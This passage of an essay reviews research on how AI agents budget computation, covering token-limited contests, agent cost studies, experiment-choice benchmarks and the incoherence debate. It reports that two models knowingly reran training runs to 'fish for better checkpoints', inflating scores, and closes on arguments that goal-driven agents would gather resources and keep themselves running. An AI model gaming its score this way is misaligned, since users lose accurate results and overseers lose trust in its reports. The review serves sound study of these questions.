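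The experimenters also ran each problem separately at several budgets and used these runs to calculate the highest expected score the model could have achieved by dividing the same total budget differently among the problems. The table shows the number of problems solved out of six at the looser limit, followed by this calculated best.

| Model | Math | Programming | Abstract reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
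| Claude Opus 4.8, no tools | 4.18 (4.96) | 2.68 (3.48) | 2.52 (4.15) |
| Claude Opus 4.8, with tools | 4.85 (5.02) | 4.52 (5.08) | 5.12 (5.34) |
| GPT-5.5, with tools | 4.40 (5.32) | 4.80 (5.53) | 4.72 (5.24) |
| Hy-3, with tools | 1.56 (4.16) | 1.38 (3.56) | 0.80 (4.32) |

With tools, Claude Opus 4.8 came within about half a problem of the best score in every subject, while Hy-3, an open model from Tencent, fell far short. That best score is again calculated with hindsight, so even a very good planner would miss it by a little, which makes the small gaps more impressive. The test limited actions, so it doesn't show whether a model saves tokens.

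GPT-5.5's results without tools are hard to interpret because it seems to have run with little or no hidden reasoning. At the tighter limit, an even split of its budget gave each math problem 38 tokens, which implies that it used only about 1,140 tokens on six olympiad problems when it had no limit.

Position affected the newer models too. Without tools, all six models in the main comparison were less accurate on the last problem than on the first, under both limits. Of the tokens that the experimenters could attribute to a specific problem, the models spent 21% to 53% on the first problem at the tighter limit and 17% to 24% at the looser one. The order was random, and an even share would have been 17%. Wang and colleagues report that an even split would have beaten some models at the looser limit, but their method counts a problem as solved if any of up to 25 separate attempts succeeded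 within its share of the tokens. A model working through the contest gets only one try, so this comparison favors the even split.

They also checked whether the extra text alone made problems harder by showing two models all six problems but asking them to solve only one. Accuracy was 1.1 points lower on average than when the problem appeared alone. Seeing other questions may therefore explain only a little of the 5-point loss in the 20-question exams, although those prompts were longer and the models also had to work on the other questions.

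The study found clearer cases of underthinking. Reviewers examined problems that a model with tools missed but that the best division of the budget would have included. At the looser limit, the most common cause for four of the six models was stopping after partial progress, which accounted for 55% of these misses for GPT-5.5 and 67% for DeepSeek-V4-Pro. The models had solved these problems on their own and had enough budget for them, but stopped before submitting an answer. When the budget was tight, most models instead ran out because they had used too much of it on other problems.

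R³-Bench and TRIAGE make every problem worth one point, so neither tests whether a model works harder for a more valuable answer. The exams do test this, but not on models from the companies with the strongest ones. The evidence on GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 is therefore much more about claim (a), that agents will waste less, than about claim (b).

A rule that requires no knowledge of the answers recovered some of the lost points. Wang and colleagues made three models try every problem once before taking a second action on any of them. At the tighter limit, DeepSeek-V4-Pro's programming score rose from 2.60 to 4.10 out of 6, and the other two models also improved at programming. In math and abstract reasoning, the rule helped in some cases and hurt in others. Running a program gives quick evidence about whether more work will help, but a brief attempt at a math problem often reveals very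 little.

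## How agents spend computation on long tasks

Most of the tokens billed in a long agent task come from earlier steps, because every query includes the history. The price of a step therefore depends on everything the agent has read so far. Agarwal, Lvova and colleagues found in *The AI Era's Lines of Code?* (2026) that in summer 2026, the median call to a coding agent at JetBrains, which makes programming tools, sent about 400 times as many tokens as it received.

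### How the bill grows

Providers charge less for text that their software has already processed. For runs of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, Weinberger and Hozez (2026), in *Token Reduction Is Not Cost Reduction*, found that storing new text for reuse cost 1.25 times the ordinary input price, and each later reading cost 0.1 times that price. If N later calls reread a token, its total cost as input is

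(1.25 + 0.1·N)·p

where p is the ordinary price of an input token. Suppose an agent starts with 10,000 tokens of instructions, and each round adds 2,000 tokens, of which the model writes 500. The table applies these multipliers to the prices of Claude Fable 5.2, $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens.

| Rounds | Rereading | New input | Output | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
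| 10 | $0.13 | $0.28 | $0.20 | $0.61 |
| 50 | $2.27 | $1.08 | $1.00 | $4.35 |
| 100 | $8.55 | $2.08 | $2.00 | $12.63 |

Running ten times as many rounds costs about 21 times as much, because the model has more to reread in each later round. The tenth round costs about 6 cents and the hundredth about 20, although the model does the same amount of new work in both. An output token costs 50 times as much as a reread one, but over 50 rounds the rereading still costs more than twice as much as the output.

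Early choices are expensive for the same reason. A 20,000-token file adds 90 cents to the bill if 44 later calls reread it, but only 20 cents if the agent opens it just before the last call. The formula for the value of computation treats the cost of a computation as known, but here it depends on how many rounds will follow, which the agent can only guess. If an agent's spending tracked the marginal value of thought, as claim (b) predicts, the agent would be selective about what it reads early in a task and would require more benefit from each extra round later on.

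Rereading isn't always the largest cost. *Can your AI agent be cheaper?* (Smékal, 2026) tested Moonshot's Kimi K3 on software tasks and found that output made up 2.7% of the tokens but 51% of the cost. How the cost divides between rereading and output depends on the provider's prices, the length of the task and how much the model reasons between calls.

### Eight models on 500 software tasks

Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, ran eight models from 2025 on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real problems from software projects. The models were Claude Sonnet 3.7, 4 and 4.5, GPT-5, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro, Kimi-K2 and Qwen3-Coder. Each used the same agent software and attempted every problem four times, making 16,000 runs. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, whose costs the paper examines in detail, rereading was the largest cost in every phase of the work.

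When each model's four attempts at a problem were ranked by cost, accuracy rose modestly from the cheapest to the second cheapest and then leveled off. The expensive attempts had many more repeated views and edits of the same files. Some repetition is sensible, since an agent may need to see a file again after changing it. But the agent's history still contains everything it has read, so viewing an unchanged file again adds cost without adding information.

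Attempts that used more computation did not reliably produce better results, but without assigned budgets, this doesn't show that they should have ended sooner. An agent that introduces a bug and then takes ten rounds to remove it may end up as accurate as one that never made the mistake, and those ten rounds may well have been worth the computation once the bug was there.

Agarwal and colleagues found a similarly weak link between token use and output in everyday work. They followed 404 JetBrains engineers for five weeks. In weeks when an engineer used twice as many tokens, they made only about 10% more commits (saved changes to the code). Commits are a poor measure of value, though, and many of the company's employees also used agents for research and planning.

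The clearest sign of habit in the SWE-bench results is that the models that used the most tokens on the 230 problems every model solved also tended to use the most on the 100 every model failed, as the rival view would predict. GPT-5 and GPT-5.2 used less than half a million more tokens per problem on the failures than on the solved problems, while Kimi-K2 used about two million more. Bai and colleagues suggest that models lack a reliable way to recognize when they can't solve a problem. GPT-5's small increase doesn't prove that it has one, because it may have stopped after mistaking a failed fix for a working one.

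Human judgments of difficulty also predicted token use only weakly, with a rank correlation of 0.32. About 7% of the problems that experts expected to take under 15 minutes used more tokens than the average problem they expected to take over an hour.

### How much one attempt differs from the next

In the same study, the longest of a model's four attempts at a problem used about twice as many tokens as the shortest on average, and up to 30 times as many. In August 2026, Smékal reported a spread of 1.34 times from 2,700 runs of Kimi K3 on five problems from the same set. The runs covered twelve descriptions of each problem and three effort levels, with 15 repeats of every combination.

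The three figures are more consistent than they seem. Smékal's 1.34 is a geometric standard deviation, so if costs follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, about two thirds of runs cost between 1/1.34 and 1.34 times the typical amount. Among four such runs, the most expensive would cost on average about 1.9 times as much as the cheapest, which is close to the factor of two in the larger study.

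The factor of 30 is the most extreme result from 4,000 groups of four attempts. The variation Smékal measured would almost never produce a gap that large, so some attempts must have gone very differently from the rest, perhaps by getting stuck in a loop or giving up almost immediately. Bai and colleagues saw more variation on expensive problems, whereas Kimi K3 solved four of Smékal's five problems at least 98% of the time. Someone budgeting for an agent might expect bills to vary by a factor of about two on tasks the agent handles well, and occasionally by much more on hard ones.

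How a task was described affected Kimi K3's average cost but not the spread of its costs. Cutting a full specification down to a short account of what the user needs raised the cost by 30% on average and by 115% on one problem. Removing the concrete examples of correct behavior increased the number of rounds by 20% at low effort but by only 2% at maximum effort. The average cost per run rose from 12 cents at low effort to 56 cents at maximum, on problems that the model nearly always solved. At maximum effort, the model seems to have done a lot of work whether or not it had much to find out, so the effort setting acted more like a multiplier on the work than an upper limit.

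### Agents' forecasts of their own costs

An agent can't weigh the cost of a task without estimating it. Bai and colleagues asked each model to inspect the software project and estimate the tokens it would need, without fixing anything. The best correlation between forecasts and actual use was 0.39, for Claude Sonnet 4.5's forecasts of its output tokens, which accounts for about 15% of the variation between problems. All eight models also underestimated their use, especially of input tokens. If an agent estimates that a $3 task will cost $1, it will start the task even when solving it is worth only $2.

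Claude Sonnet 3.7 and 4 used more than twice as much computation to forecast a task as to do it. For Sonnet 4.5, the forecast took about a third as much computation as the task, and for GPT-5.2 it took less than 6%. With the two older models, an agent that always made a forecast before deciding whether to start would have done better to skip the forecasts and attempt every problem.

Smékal instead predicted costs from a trial run. When data from four problems was supplemented with one low-effort run on the fifth, which cost 11 cents, the typical error in predicting the fifth problem's cost under other descriptions and effort levels fell from 161% to 36%. But the trial is a complete attempt at the problem, and on problems like these it would usually produce a working fix. The method is therefore more useful to someone planning many similar runs than to an agent deciding whether to start one.

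### Why fewer tokens can cost more

Weinberger and Hozez, of the company PointFive, tested tools that shorten the output of commands before a coding agent reads it. Their main comparison covered 2,908 runs on 103 tasks. The most aggressive tool removed 38.4% of the tokens in this output, but the bill rose by 6.8%.

Output from commands and other tools made up only 3.3% of the total cost, so removing 38.4% of it could save only about 1.3%. The rest of the bill must have grown by about 8%. Agarwal and colleagues, citing this result in November 2026, explain that the agent took extra turns to diagnose problems and reread what the tool had removed. In the 50-round example above, one more round at the end costs about 13 cents, which cancels the saving from removing some 4,000 tokens halfway through. The tool also rearranged search results, which caused errors when they were passed to a program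 that expected to count the original lines.

These runs were short, averaging about 4.5 messages from the model, and the agent's built-in instructions and tool definitions made up about three quarters of the cost. Shortening tool output could save more on longer tasks. But changing old text can prevent the provider from reusing its earlier processing, and the text after the change then costs ten times as much. *Beyond Token Savings* (2026) found that methods using about 60% of the usual tokens on SWE-bench still cost 71% to 95% of the usual amount. On Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, some methods that used fewer tokens cost more than leaving the history unchanged.

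A training penalty that is the same for every token could therefore teach an agent to save tokens in ways that increase total computation. To train agents to use computation well on long tasks, developers would need to base the penalty on the computation used over the whole task, including the rereading.

### Choosing experiments

The strongest evidence for convergence comes from *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026), which tested how well models choose experiments. It gave 20 models eight unpublished AI research problems, in areas such as selecting training data. The model being tested decided which experiments to run and what to conclude from them, while Claude Opus 4.8 wrote and ran the code. Each attempt could use up to 40 hours on one H100 AI chip.

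The main measure is how much chip time a model needs to reach a given score. If the best expert uses 20 hours and the model uses 10, the model is twice as efficient. Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts, at least two for each problem, and compared models with the best human attempt at each problem. Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient (95% interval 1.15 to 4.37), and its attempts cost an average of $282, compared with $9,123 for the experts. The efficiency of the leading models has doubled about every three months since December 2025, and doubled about every 14 months before that.

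Choosing an experiment is a form of metareasoning, because it means deciding which large computation is worth running, and models have improved at it very quickly. It also bears on claim (c), that agents will run nearly the best program their hardware allows, because it tests the choice of method. But beating experts doesn't show that a model is close to the best program. At the recent rate, models improve eightfold in nine months, so the leading models of December 2025 were using many times more chip time than they needed, and nobody knows how much further models can improve on Opus 5.5. The models' final scores relative to the experts' have not accelerated in the same way and have doubled about every 14.6 months since 2023.

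### Why this skill may not carry over to stopping

TasteVal limits chip time but not tokens. Within a limit of 120 hours, a model can write any amount of text between experiments without losing points, so the test can't detect overthinking.

One of the experiments tested for underthinking. Jaffe and Sherburn made Claude Opus 5.0, already at maximum effort, keep writing after it started an experiment until it had produced 200,000 tokens or the experiment had finished. Its efficiency rose by a factor of 1.38, though chance could explain the gain (the interval runs from 0.86 to 2.18), and the total cost rose by 53%. If the gain is real, the model can get a result in 29 hours that used to take 40. The 11 hours saved are worth about $27 at the study's price of $2.50 an hour, while the study's figures imply an extra cost of roughly $140 per attempt. The added thinking would therefore not be worth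 its cost for experiments on one chip, but it would be for experiments that use six or more at once. An agent of the kind (b) describes would think more when its experiments used more chips, but TasteVal can't test for this because all of its problems use a single chip.

In some ways, choosing experiments is also an easier kind of metareasoning than deciding whether to keep reasoning. An experiment returns a score, so a model can tell during the task which ideas are working, whereas a paragraph of reasoning usually produces no score. An hour of chip time costs as much as 62,500 output tokens at Fable 5.2's price, so careful thought about how to use it is cheap by comparison, but deciding whether to write another paragraph can take about as many tokens as writing it. Models are also trained on a great deal of text about machine-learning experiments, but their cost forecasts suggest that they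 have learned little about their own use of computation.

The transcripts show some of this gap. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely stopped an experiment early unless there was a bug. It also rarely repeated an experiment to measure how much the result varied by chance, whereas the strongest experts measured this first and later ignored improvements smaller than that variation. When Jaffe and Sherburn withheld the scoring method on four problems, Opus 5.0's efficiency fell from 1.12 times the experts' to 0.54 times. The drop suggests that models may use computation less efficiently without a reliable score to follow, though four problems are too few to rule out chance.

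### When experiments produce little

The research group Epoch AI gave two models a much larger computing budget and got much weaker results. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (2026), Owen and Bye report that GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 could each use up to 3,000 hours of chip time, 75 times the TasteVal limit, to invent a better way of training a language model. Epoch AI compared their methods with a recent human method that neither model had seen. After an adjustment for its slower training, Sol's method achieved 15% of the human method's gain, while Fable 5's produced no real improvement.

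Both models used some of their budget to repeat nearly identical training runs until one scored well by luck. Their transcripts show that they recognized this would inflate the results, and Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". The reruns would make sense if only the reported score counted, because the best of ten equally good runs scores about 1.5 standard deviations above the average. But they did not help anyone who wanted a better method. An agent can therefore be quite good at using computation to raise its score while wasting that computation from the user's point of view.

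Claude Fable 5.1 may also have been underthinking when it tried to implement the human method but gave up after several disappointing experiments. It had probably seen the method during training. In hindsight it should have continued, though its results may have given it little reason to.

The two studies are compatible. TasteVal's problems have fast, reliable scores, and the best entries combined or adapted known techniques. Epoch AI asked for a new technique on a single problem and didn't test Opus 5.5. Together, the results suggest that agents spend computation on experiments effectively when feedback is fast and reliable and known techniques are enough.

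### Showing agents their budget

A running count may help agents that misjudge how much computation they have used. *Budget-Aware Tool Use Enables Effective Agent Scaling* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested this with agents that search the web to answer hard questions. After each tool call, the software showed the agent how many searches and page visits it had used and how many remained. With limits of 100 searches and 100 page visits, accuracy rose by 1.0 to 2.6 percentage points in all nine combinations of three models (Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4) and three sets of questions.

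The table gives the results for Gemini 2.5 Pro on BrowseComp, one of the three sets.

| Display | Limit per tool | Accuracy | Average searches | Cost per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | 10 | 10.3% | 7.9 | 5.2 cents |
| No | 30 | 10.5% | 13.8 | 8.0 cents |
| No | 100 | 12.6% | 14.2 | 9.9 cents |
| Yes | 10 | 12.8% | 8.5 | 6.8 cents |

Liu and colleagues emphasize that an agent with the display and a limit of 10 matched the accuracy of one with no display and a limit of 100, at 31% lower cost. But when both agents had a limit of 10, the one with the display cost 31% more. The extra 1.6 cents per question raised accuracy by 2.5 percentage points, so each additional right answer cost about 64 cents. That is a good price for many users, but the higher cost means the display improved accuracy by getting the agent to do more.

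Part of this gain may be due to chance. Without the display, raising the limit from 30 to 100 searches added 2.1 points even though the agent made hardly any more searches, so differences of about two points may often arise by chance. Scores were higher with the display in all nine combinations, which is better evidence that it helps. Without the display, Gemini 2.5 Pro stopped after an average of 14 searches, even when it had 100 available and was getting seven out of eight questions wrong.

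The display also included an instruction to "make the best use of the available resources", which the agents may have taken as encouragement to use more of them. An agent can learn from its remaining allowance how much it may spend, but not whether another search is worth the resources it would use, so these results don't test (b).

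## What each outcome means for predicting behavior

The closer agents come to bounded optimality, the more an observer can predict about their behavior from the stakes, the price of tokens, and how quickly reasoning improves the answer. The observer then needs to know less about the agents' training and past behavior.

### If agents come close to the optimum

In the worked example, reasoning can raise accuracy to 90% at most. An error is avoidable if unlimited reasoning would have corrected it. If tokens cost c dollars per thousand and a right answer is worth V dollars, an agent that stops at the best point makes avoidable errors at a rate of

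2c / V

as long as the question is worth any reasoning at all. The table compares this agent with one that always uses 3,670 tokens, at 4 cents per thousand.

| Value of a right answer | Tokens, best stopping | Avoidable errors, best stopping | Avoidable errors, fixed habit |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0.10 | 0 | 50% | 8% |
| $1 | 3,670 | 8% | 8% |
| $10 | 8,270 | 0.8% | 8% |
| $100 | 12,880 | 0.08% | 8% |

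The first agent's avoidable errors cost its user an average of 8 cents per question whenever the stakes are above 16 cents. The second agent's avoidable errors cost an average of 8 cents on a $1 question and $8 on a $100 question. An observer could therefore tell the two apart by their error rates, even if the provider hid the token counts.

Ordinary decision theory ignores the cost of thinking and predicts that an agent will act as it would after unlimited reasoning. For a near-optimal agent, this prediction is excellent on questions worth $100 and poor on questions worth 10 cents, where the agent guesses. Lower token prices improve the prediction in the same way as higher stakes.

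Near-optimal agents would also fail on problems too hard to be worth solving. Suppose an agent has a 10% chance of solving a problem if it uses 50,000 tokens, which cost $2. Trying is worthwhile only if a right answer is worth more than $20. When a right answer is worth only $15, the agent should give up almost immediately every time. If the price of tokens fell by half, it should start using all 50,000. An observer who knew the agent's ability could predict this jump, but one who had only watched it give up might conclude that it couldn't solve such problems.

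Arbital's *Epistemic and instrumental efficiency* describes Yudkowsky's idea of efficiency. An agent is efficient relative to an observer, within some domain, if it never makes a real error that the observer can systematically predict. Its estimates can be wrong, but the observer can't tell in which direction, much as an ordinary investor can't tell whether a heavily traded share will rise or fall next month. Its strategies are at least as good, by its own preferences, as any the observer can think of. A casual chess player who sees a strong program make a strange move should conclude that the move is better than it looks. The player can't predict the program's moves but can predict that it will win. In a comment on the article, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano objected that efficiency roughly requires an agent to be smarter than the observer in every way, and that neither the safety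 problem nor the agent's economic value changes much at that threshold. Yudkowsky agreed that people often assume efficiency when their conclusions need much less.

Efficiency is relative to an observer, so an agent can be boundedly optimal for its machine and still make errors that someone else can predict. An agent that guesses on a 10-cent question isn't efficient relative to a person who spends an hour on it, because that person can predict many of its errors. But the person couldn't suggest a better stopping point, because the computation needed to correct those errors would be worth more than the correction. Similarly, someone who expects a near-optimal agent to waste 10,000 tokens on a question has probably misjudged how hard the question is or what the answer is worth.

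### If agents follow habits

If agents stay far from the optimum, an observer has to measure each model's habits. Some habits are quite regular. *Humans and LLMs Diverge on Probabilistic Inferences* (2026) gave reasoning models inferences that are likely or unlikely but not certain. In 90 of 100 sampled chains of reasoning, the model considered alternative scenarios before it answered. Models also tended to write more about items on which people's answers were more uncertain, with a correlation of 0.50 for Gemini 3. The time people took to answer was a much weaker predictor, with a correlation of 0.25 at best. An observer could use the uncertainty in people's answers to forecast token use on such items without knowing what an answer was worth.

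A model's final decision can also be predictable early on. *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* (2026) studied whether four open models, including Qwen3-8B and GPT-OSS-20B, refused or complied with requests. The experimenters kept the first part of a model's reasoning, had the model continue from it many times, and measured disagreement among the outcomes on a scale from 0 to 1. After only 20% of the reasoning, disagreement was below 0.2, roughly what results when 19 of 20 continuations end the same way. The other 80% could still have mattered if nearly all the continuations reversed the answer the model would have given at that point. But between 70% and 97% of prompts got the same result with thinking as without it, so such reversals must have been uncommon.

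Habits measured on one model may not apply to another. Zhai and colleagues sorted each model's attempts at MATH-500 problems into ten groups by length. DeepSeek-R1 was right 93% of the time in its third and fourth shortest groups but only 44% of the time in its longest. For the 7-billion-parameter model distilled from it, accuracy fell from 91% to 24%. Qwen3-30B-Thinking was right 84% of the time in its longest group, only a few points below its best. A very long attempt is therefore a strong sign that DeepSeek-R1's answer is wrong but tells us almost nothing about Qwen3's, although both are 2025 models.

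Predictions from habits can also fail when conditions change. For example, an agent may have learned to stop once two checks agree, which works well if the checks tend to go wrong for different reasons. If both rely on the same outdated document, the agent will stop just as early and be wrong. An observer who understood why the habit had worked could predict this failure, even though the agent's record on earlier tasks, including its token counts, would not reveal it.

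People who know an agent's habits can exploit them. In the exam study, models put less effort into later questions almost regardless of their point value. If a customer's agent reviewed contracts the same way, a supplier could put the worst clause near the end. Someone could also run up an agent's bill by placing a difficult puzzle on a web page it was likely to read. An agent that matched its effort to the stakes would be harder to exploit, but it would have to learn the stakes from a source the other party didn't control.

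### Efficient on familiar tasks, habitual elsewhere

Agents may also come close to the optimum on the tasks they meet most often and follow habits on the rest. Bales notes that maximizing expected utility only on a narrower range of tasks would be more manageable and would keep many of the benefits.

*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes a similar pattern in revealed-preference tests, which check whether one consistent set of preferences could explain all of a model's choices. The survey reports that language models can look rational in some narrow domains and fragile in others, and that results vary with the prompt, the model and its version. These tests measure what models choose rather than how long they think, but they suggest that good results in one domain are weak evidence about another.

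Even a severe limit on an agent's judgment might not show up on familiar tasks. Suppose an agent has learned to stop at the right point for stakes up to $10 but treats anything more valuable as worth $10. On a $1,000 question with the usual accuracy curve, it uses 8,270 tokens when it should use about 17,480. Its accuracy is 89.2% instead of 90.0%, a difference that an observer would need thousands of questions to detect. If progress on another $1,000 question comes one tenth as fast, the agent stops at about 36,700 tokens when it should continue to about 128,800. Its accuracy is then 82% instead of 90%, and stopping early costs its user about $75 per question. Predictions based on the agent's record would be least accurate on valuable problems that need more thought than any it met in training.

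An observer in this situation has to judge how closely a new task resembles the training tasks, but companies disclose little about those. The observer can instead check whether the agent still responds to stakes on the new task before relying on decision theory to predict its behavior.

### Why one observation settles nothing

Suppose an observer sees an agent use 20,000 tokens on a question from the worked example. The agent has wasted most of them if a right answer is worth $1, but has stopped at exactly the right point if it is worth about $3,500. The same length would be ideal on the $1 question if tokens cost about one cent per million instead of $40. If progress came about three and a half times as slowly, 20,000 tokens would be right for a $10 question. Economists call it an identification problem when several explanations fit the data equally well, so that no one can tell from the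 data which is correct.

Varying the stakes helps distinguish these explanations. If the agent stops at the best point, making a right answer ten times as valuable should add about 4,600 tokens. An agent with a fixed habit of using 20,000 tokens would add none. An agent that has learned to write 30% more when a prompt mentions large sums would add 6,000 here, but it would also add 30% on questions it was certain to get right.

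An agent could still mislead the observer if it responds correctly to changes in stakes but acts as if every answer were worth 3,500 times its stated value. It uses 20,000 tokens on a $1 question and 24,600 on a $10 question, which is exactly the increase the theory predicts, but it wastes about 57 cents per question whatever the stakes. To detect this, the observer has to compare the agent's stopping point with the best one as well as measure the change.

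The other is an agent that stops at the right point but believes that each answer carries a hidden value of about $3,500 on top of the stated one, perhaps because a mistake would damage its user's reputation. Raising the stated value from $1 to $10 would then add only about five tokens, and the agent would seem to be following a habit. Raising it to $35,000 would add about 4,800. An experiment with small stakes can't distinguish this agent from one that ignores stakes, which is a good reason to vary them widely.

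Experimenters can vary the stakes in several ways. *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* (2026) has models choose between a gamble and a sure payment in "tokens", here a play currency rather than units of text. The prompt then links the final number of tokens to extra computing cores for the recipient, to steering that makes the recipient more helpful, or to money for a person at $10 per token. Only the money version has a stated exchange rate, which an observer would need to calculate how much thinking a choice justified. The experiment measures attitudes to risk, but researchers could use the same prompts to test whether models reason longer as the payoff grows.

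*Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (2026) reports an experiment in which people took modestly longer, about 13%, and answered more accurately when the instructions gave a question high importance. The extra time went mainly to common-sense questions, with less change on math. Bounded optimality would predict this difference if extra thought helped more on the common-sense questions.

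The same problem affects attempts to infer what an agent wants. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) asked models to choose between a smaller reward soon and a larger one later, which lets an observer estimate how much extra reward a model requires to wait. For Qwen3-8B, the estimates changed when the experimenters turned thinking on or off. An observer unaware of the switch might conclude that the model's goals had changed. Most of the other models' choices didn't fit a standard pattern of discounting.

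### Inferring goals and computation limits together

One way to avoid this mistake is to estimate an agent's goals and its computation limits at the same time, using a method that Jacob, Gupta and Andreas (2023) developed in *Modeling Boundedly Rational Agents with Latent Inference Budgets*. In their example, an agent in a maze prefers an orange star to a blue one. It goes to the orange star when both are easy to find, but to the blue one when finding the orange star takes a long search. A limit on how far the agent searches explains both choices, which no fixed ranking of the stars could do by itself.

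The standard alternative is the Boltzmann model, in which an agent picks an action with probability proportional to exp(β·R), where R is how good the action is and β is how reliably the agent picks good actions. The chance of a mistake depends on how much worse it is than the best action, not on how hard the best action is to find, so the model can't explain why the agent gives up on the orange star.

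Jacob and colleagues instead let β be the number of steps for which the agent runs a search procedure. The probability of action a in situation s is then

P(a | s) = Σ_β P(β) · π(a | s, R, β)

where π is the probability that the procedure picks a after β steps, given the goals R. The sum covers all possible budgets because the observer can't see which one the agent used. The software adjusts both the goals and the probabilities of the different budgets until they best explain the observed actions. This would normally require a separate search for every budget. To avoid that, the method uses procedures that always have a current best answer, so one long search also shows what every shorter search would have chosen.

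They tested the method in three settings:

| Setting | What the observer predicts | New method | Best alternative reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mazes, simulated agents | Next move | 44% | 20% (Boltzmann) |
| Color game, players grouped by skill | Which color a speaker means | 84.0% | 83.9% (Boltzmann) |
| Color game, rounds grouped by difficulty | Which color a speaker means | 82.7% | 83.5% (Boltzmann) |
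| Chess, grouped by player's rating | Next move | 44.17% | 43.77% (another search setting) |
| Chess, grouped by time allowed | Next move | 44.15% | 43.64% (fixed search length) |

The large gain came in the mazes, where the simulated agents used the search procedure the method assumed. The method recovered their budgets of 1, 2, 5, 10 and 20 steps almost perfectly, while the Boltzmann model's estimates showed no meaningful difference between the agents. With human players, the method improved accuracy by at most about half a percentage point, and in one comparison it did slightly worse.

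The estimated budgets are more interesting than the accuracy because they let an observer learn something about how much people were thinking just from what they did. In chess, the inferred amount of search rose with the player's rating, the opponent's rating and the time allowed per move. In the color game, speakers sometimes have to consider how a listener will interpret an ambiguous word. According to the estimates, the weakest players never did this and stronger players sometimes did.

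The human experiments don't test the hardest part of the problem, though, because the observer already knew that chess players wanted to win and that speakers wanted listeners to understand them. Even in the mazes, Jacob and colleagues attribute the remaining prediction errors to mistakes about what the agents valued. The method also estimates how much an agent searches, but not why. A near-optimal player would search more under a longer time limit, but so would a player who habitually uses half the available time.

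Part of the problem is easier for AI agents, because an observer can usually read the number of tokens an agent used from the bill instead of inferring it. An experimenter with an open model can also produce the shorter searches that the method needs by cutting off the model's reasoning early. The observer still has to infer how much the agent values a right answer, and varying the stakes is probably more useful for this than collecting more examples of ordinary behavior.

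### Whether errors become more random

All of these predictions assume that an agent's mistakes are somewhat regular. In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) tested whether mistakes become less regular as reasoning gets longer. The work came out of a fellowship program at Anthropic, and they tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family in summer 2025.

They ran each model at least 30 times on the same question and split its error into two parts:

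error = bias² + variance

Bias is how far the model's average answer is from the right one, and variance is how much its answers differ between runs. Error-incoherence is variance divided by error. A model that always picks the same wrong option scores 0. If a model picks the wrong one of two options 10% of the time, its error measured by squared distance is 0.20, of which 0.02 is squared bias and 0.18 is variance, so its error-incoherence is 0.9.

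Error-incoherence rose with the length of reasoning on science questions, software tasks and questions about safety. Harder questions get longer reasoning, so Hägele and colleagues also compared attempts at the same question. Attempts longer than the median for that question were substantially more incoherent than shorter ones, although both groups were about equally accurate. But when the researchers gave models a larger reasoning budget, error-incoherence fell slightly for every model except Sonnet 4.

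An observer who sees that an attempt ran unusually long should be less confident about which answer it will end on, but should not expect more random errors from raising the effort setting. A near-optimal agent would also work longest when it was still unsure, and its answers would probably vary most in those cases. The link between length and randomness is therefore compatible with both good decisions about when to stop and bad habits.

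The results on model size were mixed. As Qwen3 models got larger, their errors became less incoherent on easy questions and somewhat more incoherent on the hardest, though Hägele and colleagues call the second trend noisy. The researchers also trained small networks to imitate a program that moves step by step toward the lowest point of a mathematical surface. As these networks got larger, bias fell much faster than variance, which suggests that they learned the right target before they could reach it reliably.

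RobertM (2026), in *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case*, objected to both the definition and the conclusions. By this definition, a broken model that always gives the same answer is perfectly coherent, while a model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001 is extremely incoherent, even though it hardly ever fails. RobertM also argued that larger models were at least as coherent as smaller ones in most of the experiments on size. For example, the errors of larger Gemma 3 models were less incoherent on four of five groups of questions. RobertM accepted that the paper could honestly have reported that incoherence increases with task length, but argued that one can learn almost nothing from the experiments about how a superintelligent system would fail.

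The researchers conceded part of this. In a reply to RobertM, one wrote that the word "coherence" had caused confusion and that "cross-sample error-consistency" would be more precise. They revised the paper and an accompanying blog post to refer to incoherence in errors. In another reply, they defended the findings on size by pointing out that incoherence clearly increased with intelligence in two of three kinds of experiment. But one was the imitation task, and the other was a survey in which people ranked AI models, animals and organizations by how intelligent and how coherent they seemed. Neither is strong evidence about the mistakes of large language models. In the same reply, they called the effect of task length "extremely robust", and the critics mostly didn't dispute it.

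Error-incoherence can fall as a model makes more mistakes. In the two-option example, it is 0.9 for a model that is wrong 10% of the time and 0.6 for one that is wrong 40% of the time. One commenter thought the effect of length was obvious, because harder tasks cause more mistakes and mistakes are random, but that doesn't follow from the definition.

*Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* offers a better explanation. On many questions, a short argument can make only one or two options seem plausible, while a long one can make a case for any of them. Longer attempts would end on a wider range of answers because of the questions, whichever model was answering. This would undermine conclusions about the models, but an observer could still use length to judge how predictable an answer was. *The hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes* adds that the hot mess paper's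 measure combines at least three kinds of failure with different causes and remedies. If so, an observer may need to know which kind is involved before predicting how the failures will change in later models.

The safety experiment in which the first 20% of the reasoning nearly settled the outcome may be consistent with these results. It held that 20% fixed, and much of the variation between separate attempts could arise there. It also recorded only whether the model refused, which leaves less room for answers to differ.

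### Arguments from an agent's goals

Some arguments about advanced AI predict what an agent will do from what its goals imply. Bales describes a goal of winning games of chess, with no limit on when, where or how many. An agent with this goal would have reason to acquire resources and keep itself running, since both would let it win more games. But this predicts the agent's behavior only if the agent works out the implication or has picked it up in some other way.

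This requirement still applies if the agent only needs to act as if it maximized expected utility. Bales reports an argument that acting this way in every situation is as intractable as doing the calculation, because the agent's dispositions would have to contain the solution. An agent can make the calculation easier by representing the world in less detail, but it may then leave out the details that connect chess to computing hardware.

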